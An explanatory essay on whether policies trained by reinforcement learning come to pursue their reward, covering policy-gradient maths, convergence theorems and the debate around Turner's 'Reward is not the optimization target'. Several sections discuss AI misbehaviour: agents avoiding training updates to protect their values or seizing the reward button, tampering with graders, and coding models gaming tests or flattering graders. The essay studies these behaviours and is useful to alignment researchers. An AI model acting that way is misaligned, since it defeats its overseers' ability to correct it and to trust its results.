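# Does a policy trained by reinforcement learning optimise its training reward?

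## What does reward do when a policy is trained?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system improves by trial and error. The system acts, some process scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The method became widely known through programs that play games, and it is now a standard stage in training chatbots such as ChatGPT.

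Because of the name, and because the algorithm does push reward upwards, people often describe the trained system as wanting reward. The field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, comes close to this when it describes an agent that is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes that line and also examines the reward hypothesis, Sutton's proposal that any goal can be thought of as maximising expected total reward. The hypothesis is about how a designer might write down a goal, and it holds only under certain conditions. For instance, the goal must rank every pair of outcomes, which rules out treating two goods as incomparable. The hypothesis doesn't settle what a system trained on that reward ends up pursuing, which might be the reward itself, something that accompanied reward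 in training, or nothing that anyone could usefully describe as a goal. Researchers disagree about this, and much of the disagreement is about what reward does inside the training process.

### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the temperature of the room, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Training might produce the policy "on below 70, off otherwise". The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with each reward multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The formal aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

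The finished thermostat takes in a temperature and puts out a switch setting. The rule about the two-degree band is in the training program, and an engineer can delete it after training without changing how the thermostat behaves. The reward can also differ from what the engineer wanted. If the sensor hangs right beside the heater, the thermostat can get full reward in a cold room. It therefore helps to distinguish the training reward, which is the number the training process assigned, from the intended goal, which is what the designers wanted.

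In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and its probabilities depend on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, written θ. Training changes these weights, and a reward can affect the policy only through them.

### Where a language model's reward comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When engineers apply reinforcement learning to it, they usually treat the prompt as the situation and the entire response as a single action with one reward. The episode then lasts one step, so reward and return are the same number. One-step problems are called bandits, after the slot machine. Unlike the thermostat, which starts with random behaviour, the language model has already learned from a vast body of text and can do a great deal before it receives any reward. Engineers keep a frozen copy of this starting model, called the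 reference policy, for comparison.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. Its scores for the policy's new responses then serve as rewards during training. In InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose recipe others copied, the reward model learned from about 33,000 prompts and the policy then trained on another 31,000, according to Lambert. Nobody can write a formula for the true quality of an answer, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) treats the reward model as a proxy, with engineers raising the proxy score in the hope that true quality rises too.

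For some tasks a program can check the answer, so engineers do not need a reward model. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, a short script extracts the final answer from the response, and the reward is 1 if that answer is 77. For code, the script runs the program against a set of tests. The reward depends only on what the script checks, so a response that reaches 77 through faulty reasoning earns the same 1 as a correct derivation. In this report, "grader" means whatever does the scoring, whether a reward model, a test suite or a person.

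RLHF usually adds a brake, the KL penalty. The training objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β sets the price of moving. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, gives the reason for it: without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of responses that exploit errors in the reward model. With it, the best attainable policy is the reference policy tilted towards high-reward responses, and a response to which the reference policy gives zero probability stays at zero however much it would earn. Practice varies here. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, some recent training recipes leave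 the penalty out, and Lambert reports the same of many reasoning models.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for a system's behaviour, given an assumption about how behaviour depends on reward. Someone who watched the thermostat for a week might infer a reward for being near 70°F. They could not tell from the switching alone whether the band was one degree wide or two, or whether a good reading earned 1 point or 100. An implicit reward is a reward function that the behaviour can be described as maximising, and a recovered reward is the estimate that a particular method returns. Neither has to match the training reward. Identifiability is the extent to which behaviour singles out one reward function among the many that would produce it.

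### One update, step by step

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy-gradient methods, which descend from the REINFORCE algorithms that Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced. A single update goes like this:

1. The policy draws a response y to a prompt x at random, according to its current probabilities.
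2. The grader scores the response. Call the score R.
3. The algorithm computes the gradient of log π(y | x), the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to y. This gradient is a direction in the space of weights: a small step along it makes y more likely.
4. The algorithm multiplies the gradient by R − b, where b is a baseline such as the average recent reward, and by a step size α called the learning rate. It adds the result to the weights.

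In symbols:

Δθ = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

The step makes the response more likely if it scored above the baseline and less likely if it scored below, because the multiplier is then negative.

The logarithm comes from differentiating the expected reward with respect to the weights. The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) × R(x, y) over all possible responses. R does not depend on the weights, so only π needs differentiating. The derivative of π equals π times the derivative of log π, so the sum becomes an average of R × ∇ log π over responses drawn from the policy. One sampled update is therefore a noisy estimate of the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The same is true in tasks with many steps. In Lambert's derivation, the terms for how the environment responds drop out because they do not depend on the weights either. The algorithm uses only the value of the reward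 and never differentiates it, so the reward can come from a human rating, a unit test or a roll of a die.

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero. It reduces noise, and R − b is called the advantage. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the main algorithm in early RLHF, gets its baseline from a second trained network that predicts the return, and it clips the update to limit how far a single batch can move a response's probability. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), popular for training on checkable answers, drops that second network and compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. If every response in the group is right, or every one is wrong, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Both algorithms keep the core of the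 update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that, with one update per batch, a common variant of GRPO is REINFORCE with the group average as baseline.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy has two possible responses, A and B. It stores one number for each, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Both logits start at 0, so each response has a probability of 50%. The reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the learning rate is 1, and the baseline is left out.

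If the policy first draws A, the gradient of log π(A) is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 for A's logit and −0.5 for B's. Multiplied by a reward of 1, this moves the logits to +0.5 and −0.5, and A's probability rises to 73%. If the policy draws A again, the step is smaller, about 0.27 in each direction, because A is already likely, and its probability rises to 82%. Had the first draw been B, the reward of 0 would have made the update zero. With a baseline of 0.5 subtracted from the reward, drawing A has a weight of +0.5 and drawing B has a weight of −0.5, so either draw raises A's probability from 50% to 62%.

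Suppose the policy could also give a third response, C, with a reward of 100 and a probability of one in a million. C is by far the best response according to the reward function, but the update uses only responses that the policy samples. If C's probability stayed fixed, 10,000 samples would have about a 1% chance of including it. The actual chance is even lower, because each update in favour of A reduces the probability of the other responses, and the first such update alone cuts C's probability by about 11%. The reward of 100 therefore almost certainly never affects the policy.

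In the rare run where C is sampled, one update adds about 100 to C's logit and subtracts about 100 in total from the other two. The reduction is split in proportion to their current probabilities, so nearly all of it falls on A if A is already by far the most likely. After that, the policy gives C almost every time. The reward function is the same in both kinds of run, which differ only in whether C was sampled.

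Suppose two engineers run this training with the same random seed, but one gives C a reward of 100 and the other gives it −100. In at least 99 runs out of 100, they end up with identical networks. Examining such a network could not reveal which reward function was used, because the difference never affected the weights. The reward multiplied the updates to the weights. The network received only the prompt as input, and it did not need to represent the reward to learn to produce A. The argument that a trained policy need not pursue its reward starts from this point.

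The toy example makes an important simplification by giving each response its own logit. In a neural network, all responses share weights, so an update in favour of A also shifts the probability of responses that resemble A, including responses to other prompts. C might become more likely because it resembles A, and the policy might then draw it, but the 100 points have no effect before that first draw. The formula shows only that reward need not be an input to the policy, and a network may still have information about its reward. For example, a game may display the score on the screen, and a language model has read a good deal about how engineers train language models.

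### Convergence theorems and the exploration they require

Convergence theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. They give conditions under which a learning algorithm must end up with a policy that maximises reward, and some cover the same update used above.

In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) studied a policy with one logit per action, trained with REINFORCE updates from sampled rewards. They proved that if there are finitely many actions, rewards are bounded and no two actions tie, then with a small enough fixed learning rate the probability of the best action goes to 1, and the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. It had been easy to show that the algorithm settles at a point where the gradient is zero, but Mei and colleagues stress that this means very little. Any policy that always takes the same action has a zero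 gradient, whether the action is good or bad.

The algorithm still succeeds because its steps shrink. In the example, the second update in favour of A was about half the size of the first. As an action comes to dominate, its updates get smaller, and Mei and colleagues showed that this keeps the probabilities of the other actions from falling faster than 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the policy draws every action infinitely often, including C, which eventually comes to dominate.

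"Sooner or later" can mean a very long wait. With the numbers above, a rough calculation puts the expected wait for the first draw of C at over a hundred billion samples, because C keeps losing probability to A in the meantime. *Small steps no more* (2025), a sequel from largely the same group, extends the guarantee to any constant learning rate. In its simulations with only four actions, one run in ten at a learning rate of 100 was still far from the best action after a million updates, as were three in ten at a learning rate of 1,000. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the limit and not how quickly a run approaches it.

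The conditions are stricter for tasks with many steps. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent reaches the best policy if training has a positive probability of starting in each possible state. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) adds a 1/t rate under a similar assumption, termed "sufficient exploration". Both results also assume exact gradients, which account for every possible action rather than only those sampled. In the toy example, an exact gradient would include C from the first step, though its push on C's logit would be about 2,500 times weaker than on A's.

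Training can take very long even with exact gradients. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks in which the number of updates needed grows as the number of states raised to a power that is itself exponential in the task's effective length. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) offers the intuition that progress stalls when the policy gives the best action a probability close to zero, as in the case of C.

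Instead of four actions, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens each, so no training run will sample each of them once, let alone infinitely often. Rare successes are also hard to learn from because the gradient estimates are noisy. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has a lemma for the case in which only some rare kind of response gets any reward. If the policy gives that kind of response with probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of the sampled gradient, in any direction, is at most √ε. If C were the only rewarded response, the ratio would be at most one in a thousand.

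Experiments on language models are consistent with this, though papers disagree about how long the effect lasts. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), training on checkable answers mostly strengthened responses that were already likely under the starting model. When correct solutions were unlikely at the start, training tended to make them even less likely. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) likewise identifies the bottleneck as correct responses that the model could give but that don't appear in sampling, even with many attempts per problem. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its toy simulation illustrates the theorem on a small scale. A likely but inferior action gains probability at first, then loses it to the better action if training continues long enough for the policy to sample that action.

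Convergence can be quick, however, when the policy already gives good responses fairly often. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) reports simulations with 100 actions in which the policy starts out choosing the best action 70% or 90% of the time and, after a short initial phase, converges at the 1/t rate. So in situations that came up constantly in training, it is reasonable to expect something close to reward-maximising behaviour among the kinds of response the policy was already trying. The theorems give no such assurance about actions the policy never took, including any way of getting reward that it never found, such as tampering with the grader.

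The theorems have another limit that would remain even with unlimited samples, which is that they only describe the probabilities of actions. In the bandit case, the fully converged policy is a short list of logits with one much larger than the rest. It maximises reward in the sense that no other policy would earn more, but it contains nothing identifiable as a representation of reward.

### Systems that compute value while they choose

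The policies described so far are model-free. The network maps a situation to action probabilities, with no explicit step for predicting and comparing the consequences of each action. Other systems have that step built in.

A chess program that uses tree search works through possible sequences of moves, scores the positions at the end of each, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. If an engineer swaps in a scoring function that gives high scores for losing the queen, the program plays differently on the next move, with no retraining. Changing the reward function of a model-free policy, by contrast, has no effect on its behaviour until further training updates its weights.

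AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is the extreme case because it maximises reward by definition. No real computer could run it. At every step it receives an observation and a reward, considers all computable environments that fit its history so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected total future reward. Intuitions about what a very capable reinforcement learner would do often come from agents specified this way, but those intuitions do not automatically apply to a network trained with policy-gradient updates.

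Many real systems fall in between. A deep Q-network, known for playing Atari games, predicts the return for each action, and the program takes the action with the highest prediction. It computes value when it chooses, but its predictions come from past training, and changing the reward function doesn't affect them until training resumes. The same is true of a tree search that scores positions with a learned network. PPO also has a network that predicts return, but uses it only to provide baselines during training. The policy doesn't use this network to choose tokens, and engineers can discard it after training.

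A policy trained with a model-free method may still plan. A large network might learn to run something like a search internally, and language models trained on checkable answers write long chains of reasoning in which they compare approaches before answering. Planning like this requires some standard for choosing between options. The update rule favours any standard that led to high-scoring responses on the samples the policy happened to draw, and that standard could be the reward or something else.

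## Why might a trained policy not pursue its reward?

Suppose engineers train a robot to collect rubbish. A person watching it presses a button whenever a piece of rubbish lands in the bin, and each press gives the training algorithm a reward of 1. After enough training, the robot clears a room quickly. People use the phrase "optimises its reward" in three ways, so whether it describes this robot depends on which meaning they intend.

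The robot may simply *score highly*, earning a lot of reward in situations like those it met in training. It may *behave as if maximising reward*, choosing whatever earns the most even in new situations. Such a robot, left alone with the button and a messy room, would press the button and leave the mess. Or it may *act for the sake of reward*, which means that its network represents reward in some form and picks actions because it predicts that they will lead to reward.

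The thermostat from the earlier example scores highly although nothing in it represents reward. Similarly, a robot that had often bumped into the button during training might press it out of habit, and so behave as if maximising reward without representing it. Conversely, an observer could not identify a robot that did act for the sake of reward by watching it clean. While a person controlled the button, cleaning would be the robot's way of getting it pressed, so it would clean as diligently as any other robot.

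### Turner's argument

The best-known case against expecting trained policies to pursue reward is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner defines a "reward optimiser" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. This definition describes behaviour, and Turner allows that such an agent might not represent reward internally. His main conclusion, though, is about motive. He holds that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward "intrinsically and primarily", although he expects some weaker, secondary values around reward. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

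The argument rests on four premises:

1. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it.
2. Thoughts about reward gain strength only if the policy already has them.
3. Selection for reward is equally selection for everything that went along with reward in training.
4. An agent that has come to value something else has a reason to stop training from overwriting that value.

The rubbish-collecting robot is Turner's example. While the robot works, its network processes images of rubbish, the position of its arm and the way to the bin, none of which involves the button. When the person presses the button, the update strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". Even if the robot later works out that button presses change its network, Turner questions whether it would seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but only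 an agent that already cared about button presses would see that as a benefit.

Turner has since softened the first two premises. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general. Training also creates new computations, or a network that starts from random weights could never learn anything. He now says that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, and that this shapes the network. He still expects updates to build on what exists. For example, an animal that already runs from wolves and is frightened by a bear may learn to run from large furry animals in general. He also dropped a flat statement that agents that don't think about reward before receiving it will not become reward optimisers. He wrote instead that the most direct way to become one seems to be to already make decisions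 motivated by reward.

Early in training, a robot's policy might by chance think "if I put the rubbish away, I will get reward". Turner argued in 2022 that, in a room with blue walls, it could just as well think "if I put the rubbish away, the wall will be blue", and that nobody expects training to produce a policy obsessed with blue walls. The comparison is weak because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, so thinking about it never helps to tell a good action from a bad one. Reward does vary with the robot's actions, so predicting it would be useful to the policy.

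### Selection and the example of evolution

Training selects for policies that get high reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't imply those policies aim for reward. Turner's counterexample is evolution, which selected organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on, and produced humans, who mostly care about other things.

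More specifically, he argues that if a policy gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal. If the goal is the only red object around, it also selects for reaching red objects. Policies that pursue reward, the goal or red objects all score equally highly, so the rewards alone cannot favour one over another.

The evolution example shows that the inference is invalid, but it is a poor guide to how often the conclusion is false. Human brains have their own learning processes, and evolution never updated anyone's brain directly in response to each decision, the way gradient descent updates a network. In the comments on Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, called the human case fairly weak evidence, because a good deal goes on in human brains besides a search for policies that earn reward. Turner also acknowledges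 in a footnote, awkwardly for his argument, that he thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry.

### Protecting existing values

The fourth premise concerns capable agents that can foresee the effects of their own training. Suppose the robot has come to value rooms free of rubbish. It predicts that if it presses the button, the updates will turn it into a button-presser and the rubbish will stay on the floor. That is a bad result by its present values, so it doesn't press the button. The same reasoning applies to almost any value the robot might have. Turner compares it with people who avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicts.

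In an exchange with Christiano, Turner gave a more precise version. An agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for finding raspberries comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If it can foresee that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, it can stay out of the maze, and the reward of 100 never produces an update. The effect is the same as with response C in the earlier example, but here the agent avoids the large reward deliberately. Jacob Cannell, another participant, thought this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent able to predict its own updates could also predict the reward and would presumably go and get it. He bet that EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model of its environment, would take the blueberry. Turner replied that people noticed that indulging a vice strengthens the desire for it long before they knew that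 the brain has reward circuitry.

Daniel Filan raised the further difficulty that training in a complicated environment should itself reinforce a habit of trying new things in case they turn out well. This habit would push an agent towards the most rewarding option it knows how to reach. Turner expected the habit to become more selective with experience, just as people who enjoy exploring mathematics or art are rarely curious about a life of crime.

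Neither side had experiments on this point. The premise assumes that the agent has foresight and a value worth protecting, so it could at best explain why an agent keeps a value it already has, not how that value arose. It also doesn't guarantee that the robot will leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that such an agent would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from using it to change its values.

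### Reward functions and utility functions

Turner's second main claim is that a reward function is not a kind of utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Turner thinks most practitioners read rewards this way, so that a reward of 1 for binned rubbish means that binned rubbish is worth 1. He recommends thinking of rewards as a reinforcement schedule, with each reward chosen for its effect on the network. His main example is reward shaping, in which engineers give extra reward for intermediate steps to speed up learning. A robot might get 0.1 for moving towards a piece of rubbish, though no one thinks the movement is worth anything in itself.

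This is compatible with the reward hypothesis that Abel and colleagues examined, although the two seem to conflict. A designer may be able to write down a goal as a reward function, and an ideal planner like AIXI would then pursue it. Training a network on the same rewards doesn't give it that goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, similarly replied to Turner that reward functions often do have the structure of objectives, and that anyone with access to AIXI could build a reward maximiser directly. Turner accepted AIXI and other hand-coded planners as exceptions, but didn't expect advanced AI to be built that way.

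Turner concluded that designers should ask what kind of thinking a given reward would build, rather than look for a reward function that would be safe to maximise. The researcher Richard Ngo considered this an overcorrection. He argued that rewards are still one of the few strong ways to influence a network, and that it is reasonable to expect that rewarding an agent for lying will make it less honest. Turner agreed about obvious cases like this, but doubted that anyone knew enough about how rewards shape cognition to say that one reward function was better than another in less obvious cases.

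### Earlier versions of the argument

Much of this appeared three years earlier in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very well because a human designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching, so it is not an optimiser. Similarly, according to the paper, training optimises every network for something, but the network itself may or may not be an optimiser.

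*Risks from Learned Optimization* distinguishes three objectives. The *base objective* is the criterion the training algorithm uses to select a policy, which in reinforcement learning is usually expected return. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, the *mesa-objective* is the criterion it uses in its own search (the paper uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"). The *behavioural objective* is whatever the system appears to be optimising, defined as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its behaviour. It is one form of implicit reward. Arguably every object has a behavioural objective, because anything can be described as maximising a reward of 1 for doing what it does and 0 for anything else, though this description isn't useful for an object like a bottle cap.

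One example is an agent trained on mazes in which all the doors are red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward in every training maze. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, it may go to a door or, just as competently, to a red object. Either way it scored highly in training, but only if it goes to a door does it still behave as if maximising the training reward.

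*Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an informal account by co-author Vladimir Mikulik, connects the argument to the training mechanism. Training uses reward only to adjust the policy between actions, so the policy never has direct access to it. Mikulik holds that nothing can pursue what it cannot access directly, and concludes that the policy must have some other objective, if it has one at all. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) restates Turner's argument along the same lines. Ringer compares training to a breeder who tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. He thinks this analogy is closer than the one most people picture, in which a trainer gives a dog a biscuit for sitting. The breeder eventually has a dog that sits on command, although no dog has ever received a biscuit. Ringer infers that any goal the model learns will be something other than getting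 more reward.

That inference and Mikulik's both go too far. People pursue things they have no direct access to, as when someone saves for grandchildren who will inherit only after the saver's death. They need only an idea of the thing and beliefs about how to bring it about. Similarly, a network that has learned the idea of a grader from elsewhere can choose actions by their predicted score without ever observing a score. The training mechanism shows that a policy can learn without aiming at reward, but it doesn't rule out a policy that does aim at it.

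Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper, told Turner that his basic point was already in that paper. Turner answered that even this paper consistently treats reward as an objective. It calls expected return the "base objective" and compares the network's own objective with it, as if the two were the same kind of thing. He would have preferred a name like "cognitive-update-generator". Van Merwijk replied that this was a question of words, because people who agree that reward affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations will make the same predictions about any trained network, whether or not they call reward an objective. Van Merwijk seems to be right about the predictions. The wording may still affect how people reason, and Turner said that he regularly had to explain the point to experienced researchers who had read the earlier work. After rereading *Utility ≠ Reward*, Turner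 said it treated the point better than he had remembered.

### When reward and the task differ slightly

Christiano's main objection is to the claim that selecting for reward selects equally for whatever accompanies it. He argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Gradient descent should then favour the first approach unless reward and task completion coincide perfectly, which almost never happens.

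Suppose a grader prefers a flawed answer on 5 tasks out of 100. A policy that always aims for the correct answer scores 95, and one that always aims for the answer the grader prefers scores 100. Those 5 tasks come up in ordinary training, so the difference affects the updates even without rare exploration. The claim that training selects equally for pursuing reward and for pursuing something that accompanies it therefore holds only if the two always occurred together, as reward and the colour of the doors did in the maze.

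Steve Byrnes, who works on brain-like AI, partly defended the view that a trained policy might not pursue its reward. Reward may correlate almost perfectly with task completion in an agent's first training examples, so the agent might come to value the task first and protect that value later. Technical features of training, such as regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions, could also outweigh a small difference in reward. Lukas Finnveden replied that this was plausible if reward and the task diverged only in extreme cases, such as an AI taking over the reward channel, but much less plausible if small differences were everywhere. Under RLHF, a policy can almost always get slightly more reward by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

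For language models, Finnveden's description looks closer to the truth. But a policy can exploit a grader's errors through separate habits, such as flattery and a confident tone, without any general aim of pleasing the grader. A policy with such habits and a policy with the general aim would both behave as if maximising reward on the training tasks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the general aim. It suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because training reinforces widely applicable patterns of thought more often. Turner had already considered this argument in 2022. If an agent both solves mazes and writes sonnets, thinking about reward could be reinforced by both activities, and maze-solving skills by only one. He answered that the same training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities for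 other reasons.

### What textbooks mean by "agent"

Turner accused reinforcement learning textbooks of teaching that trained agents maximise reward. Filan defended the passages Turner quoted. One survey describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximises long-run reinforcement, and Filan argued that "agent" there includes the learning algorithm, whose purpose is to find such a policy. He read another passage, about animals, as using "rewards" for things the animal values, such as food, which makes it true almost by definition that animals pursue rewards. Turner read the second passage differently, and they did not resolve the disagreement.

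Ngo suggested separating the optimisation target of the algorithm from that of the policy, and predicted that most researchers would answer sensibly if asked about each. This distinction removes much of the apparent conflict, because the algorithm adjusts weights towards higher expected reward, while the policy may or may not choose actions for the sake of reward. Turner admitted that he had been uncharitable to at least one well-known paper, but still thought the confusion was real. He reported that at a later workshop Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, presented reward maximisation as what reinforcement learning produces, and disagreed when Turner questioned this.

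### A network that learns while it runs

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued that the claim fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that does its own learning and planning. Researchers call this meta-learning. His example is a choice between two levers, where only one is good and which one it is changes from time to time.

A simple network that receives no input and picks one of two levers fits Turner's description exactly. If an engineer trains it with REINFORCE and the left lever gives more reward, the network learns to pick left. If the engineer then stops training and swaps the levers, the network keeps picking left indefinitely.

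The engineer then trains a recurrent network, which has a memory, by the same method. This network receives the history of its choices and rewards as input, and the levers swap many times during training. After training, the engineer fixes the weights and swaps the levers again. The network picks the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches to the other one, although only the contents of its memory have changed.

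The number of failures it needs before changing levers can be calculated. Suppose the good lever pays out 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. Each failure then multiplies the odds that the levers have swapped by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the odds of a swap were 1 to 50 at the start, four failures in a row bring them to about 0.6 to 1, and a fifth to about 1.4 to 1, so the best policy is to change levers after the fifth failure. REINFORCE does not do this calculation, but it favours networks that do something equivalent, because they get more reward.

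Gwern's example shows that model-free training can produce reward-maximising behaviour in changed conditions. It is less clear whether the recurrent network acts for the sake of reward, because it responds to a number in its input and would presumably keep pulling the left lever if someone fed it false 1s for doing so. The example also depends on the network seeing its past rewards and on the levers swapping so often that tracking rewards helps it get more reward. Where either condition is missing, the result may be more like the first network. Gwern himself doesn't draw a sharp line between model-free and model-based algorithms, and notes that a model-based one can also produce a policy that doesn't optimise reward. His objection doesn't refute Turner's claim that reward is not *in general* the target, but Turner's choice of algorithm does little to support that claim.

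### Systems with search built in

Turner's arguments are weakest for systems that search through possible futures when they act. He expects AIXI to optimise reward but doesn't expect this of a tree search that scores positions with a trained network. He suggests that the difference depends mainly on how much of a system's computation is search done when it chooses an action.

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a difficult case for this view. Its training reward depended only on whether it won or lost, and it chose moves partly by playing out simulated games to the end and counting wins and losses. It represented the rewarded result and selected moves because they led to it, so during a game it acted for the sake of reward in a fairly literal sense. But the reward was for victory on a simulated board, and AlphaGo had no moves that could affect the computer's record of the result. It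 therefore could not have faced Turner's choice between reward and the task, since winning the game achieved both.

### A narrower claim

Max H, a LessWrong contributor, proposed a more cautious version of Turner's thesis, that running a policy trained with current methods does not *necessarily* produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function. He found this more obviously true but less interesting. A commenter questioned whether it was narrower, since Turner seemed mainly concerned with whether an AI would rewrite its own reward calculation, while Max H's version is about maximising the reward function as designed. Max H was also describing current methods, whereas Turner meant his claim to hold as systems become much more capable.

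Max H added that the researchers who use reinforcement learning do want high reward. They compare algorithms by how much reward the resulting policies earn, and keep the ones that do best. A method selected this way might produce policies closer to true reward maximisers than a method chosen for convenience in an experiment. Turner agreed that the point was worth making, but thought the researchers' selection was probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

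### Language models already know about reward

Turner's premise that thoughts about reward must already be present matters most for a network that starts from random weights. Such a network knows nothing at first, and training would give it other habits, and perhaps other values, before it could form a concept of reward. A language model, however, has already been trained on a vast amount of text when reinforcement learning starts, including text about rewards, graders and AI systems that try to get high scores.

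In 2022, Wei Dai, a computer scientist, described how an agent that receives its reward as an input might come to pursue it. A curious agent notices the number, sees that it depends on its own behaviour, and at some point considers trying to increase it. Even if the agent decides against this at first, a small change to the weights that reversed the decision would raise its reward, so training would favour the change. Pope objected that training can do this only if the agent sometimes tries to increase the number. Pretraining makes such attempts much more likely.

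The update rule gives an idea of how much difference this makes. Suppose a policy has two ways of approaching a problem, one that considers what the grader will reward and one that considers only the task, with a single logit for each. If it takes the first approach with probability *p*, the average push on that approach's logit is

α × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward when considering the grader − average reward otherwise)

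The push is negligible when *p* is one in a million and about 10,000 times stronger when *p* is 1%. But the last factor must still be positive. If considering the grader earns no more reward than considering the task, training won't systematically favour it, however often it occurs. Pretraining therefore removes one obstacle to reward-seeking, but Christiano's question of whether thinking about reward earns more remains open.

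Turner has accepted the objection. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he says he had not understood in 2022 that language models are already "literate" when reinforcement learning begins, and he no longer endorses the argument that reward-seeking would have to form before a policy knew about reward. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did then, partly for this reason and partly because models may have learned the idea that clever AIs always try to get reward from their training text, and may act on it.

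### What Turner still claims

The later essay still defends three claims: reward is not *by definition* what a trained policy optimises, reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings, and systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily optimise their reward signal. The first follows from the update rule, and none of the objections affects it. The second is largely a recommendation about how to describe rewards. Evidence could overturn only the third, which now has less support than in 2022. For language models, Turner can no longer rely on the absence of thoughts about reward, and equal selection fails wherever graders make exploitable errors. The premise about protecting values applies only to agents that already have other values and can foresee their own training.

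Turner distinguishes two behaviours that are both called "reward hacking". In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended solution that scores well. Coding models often do this by writing programs that merely print the answers a test expects. In *reward optimisation*, a model tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. Many readers thought that the behaviour of recent models had already refuted the prediction, and Gwern cited reward hacking by coding models as proof that language models do optimise reward. Turner regards almost all the reward hacking seen so far as specification gaming. He also thinks the question isn't settled when a model writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" in its reasoning, because the model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from its training text, seeking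 reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward itself.

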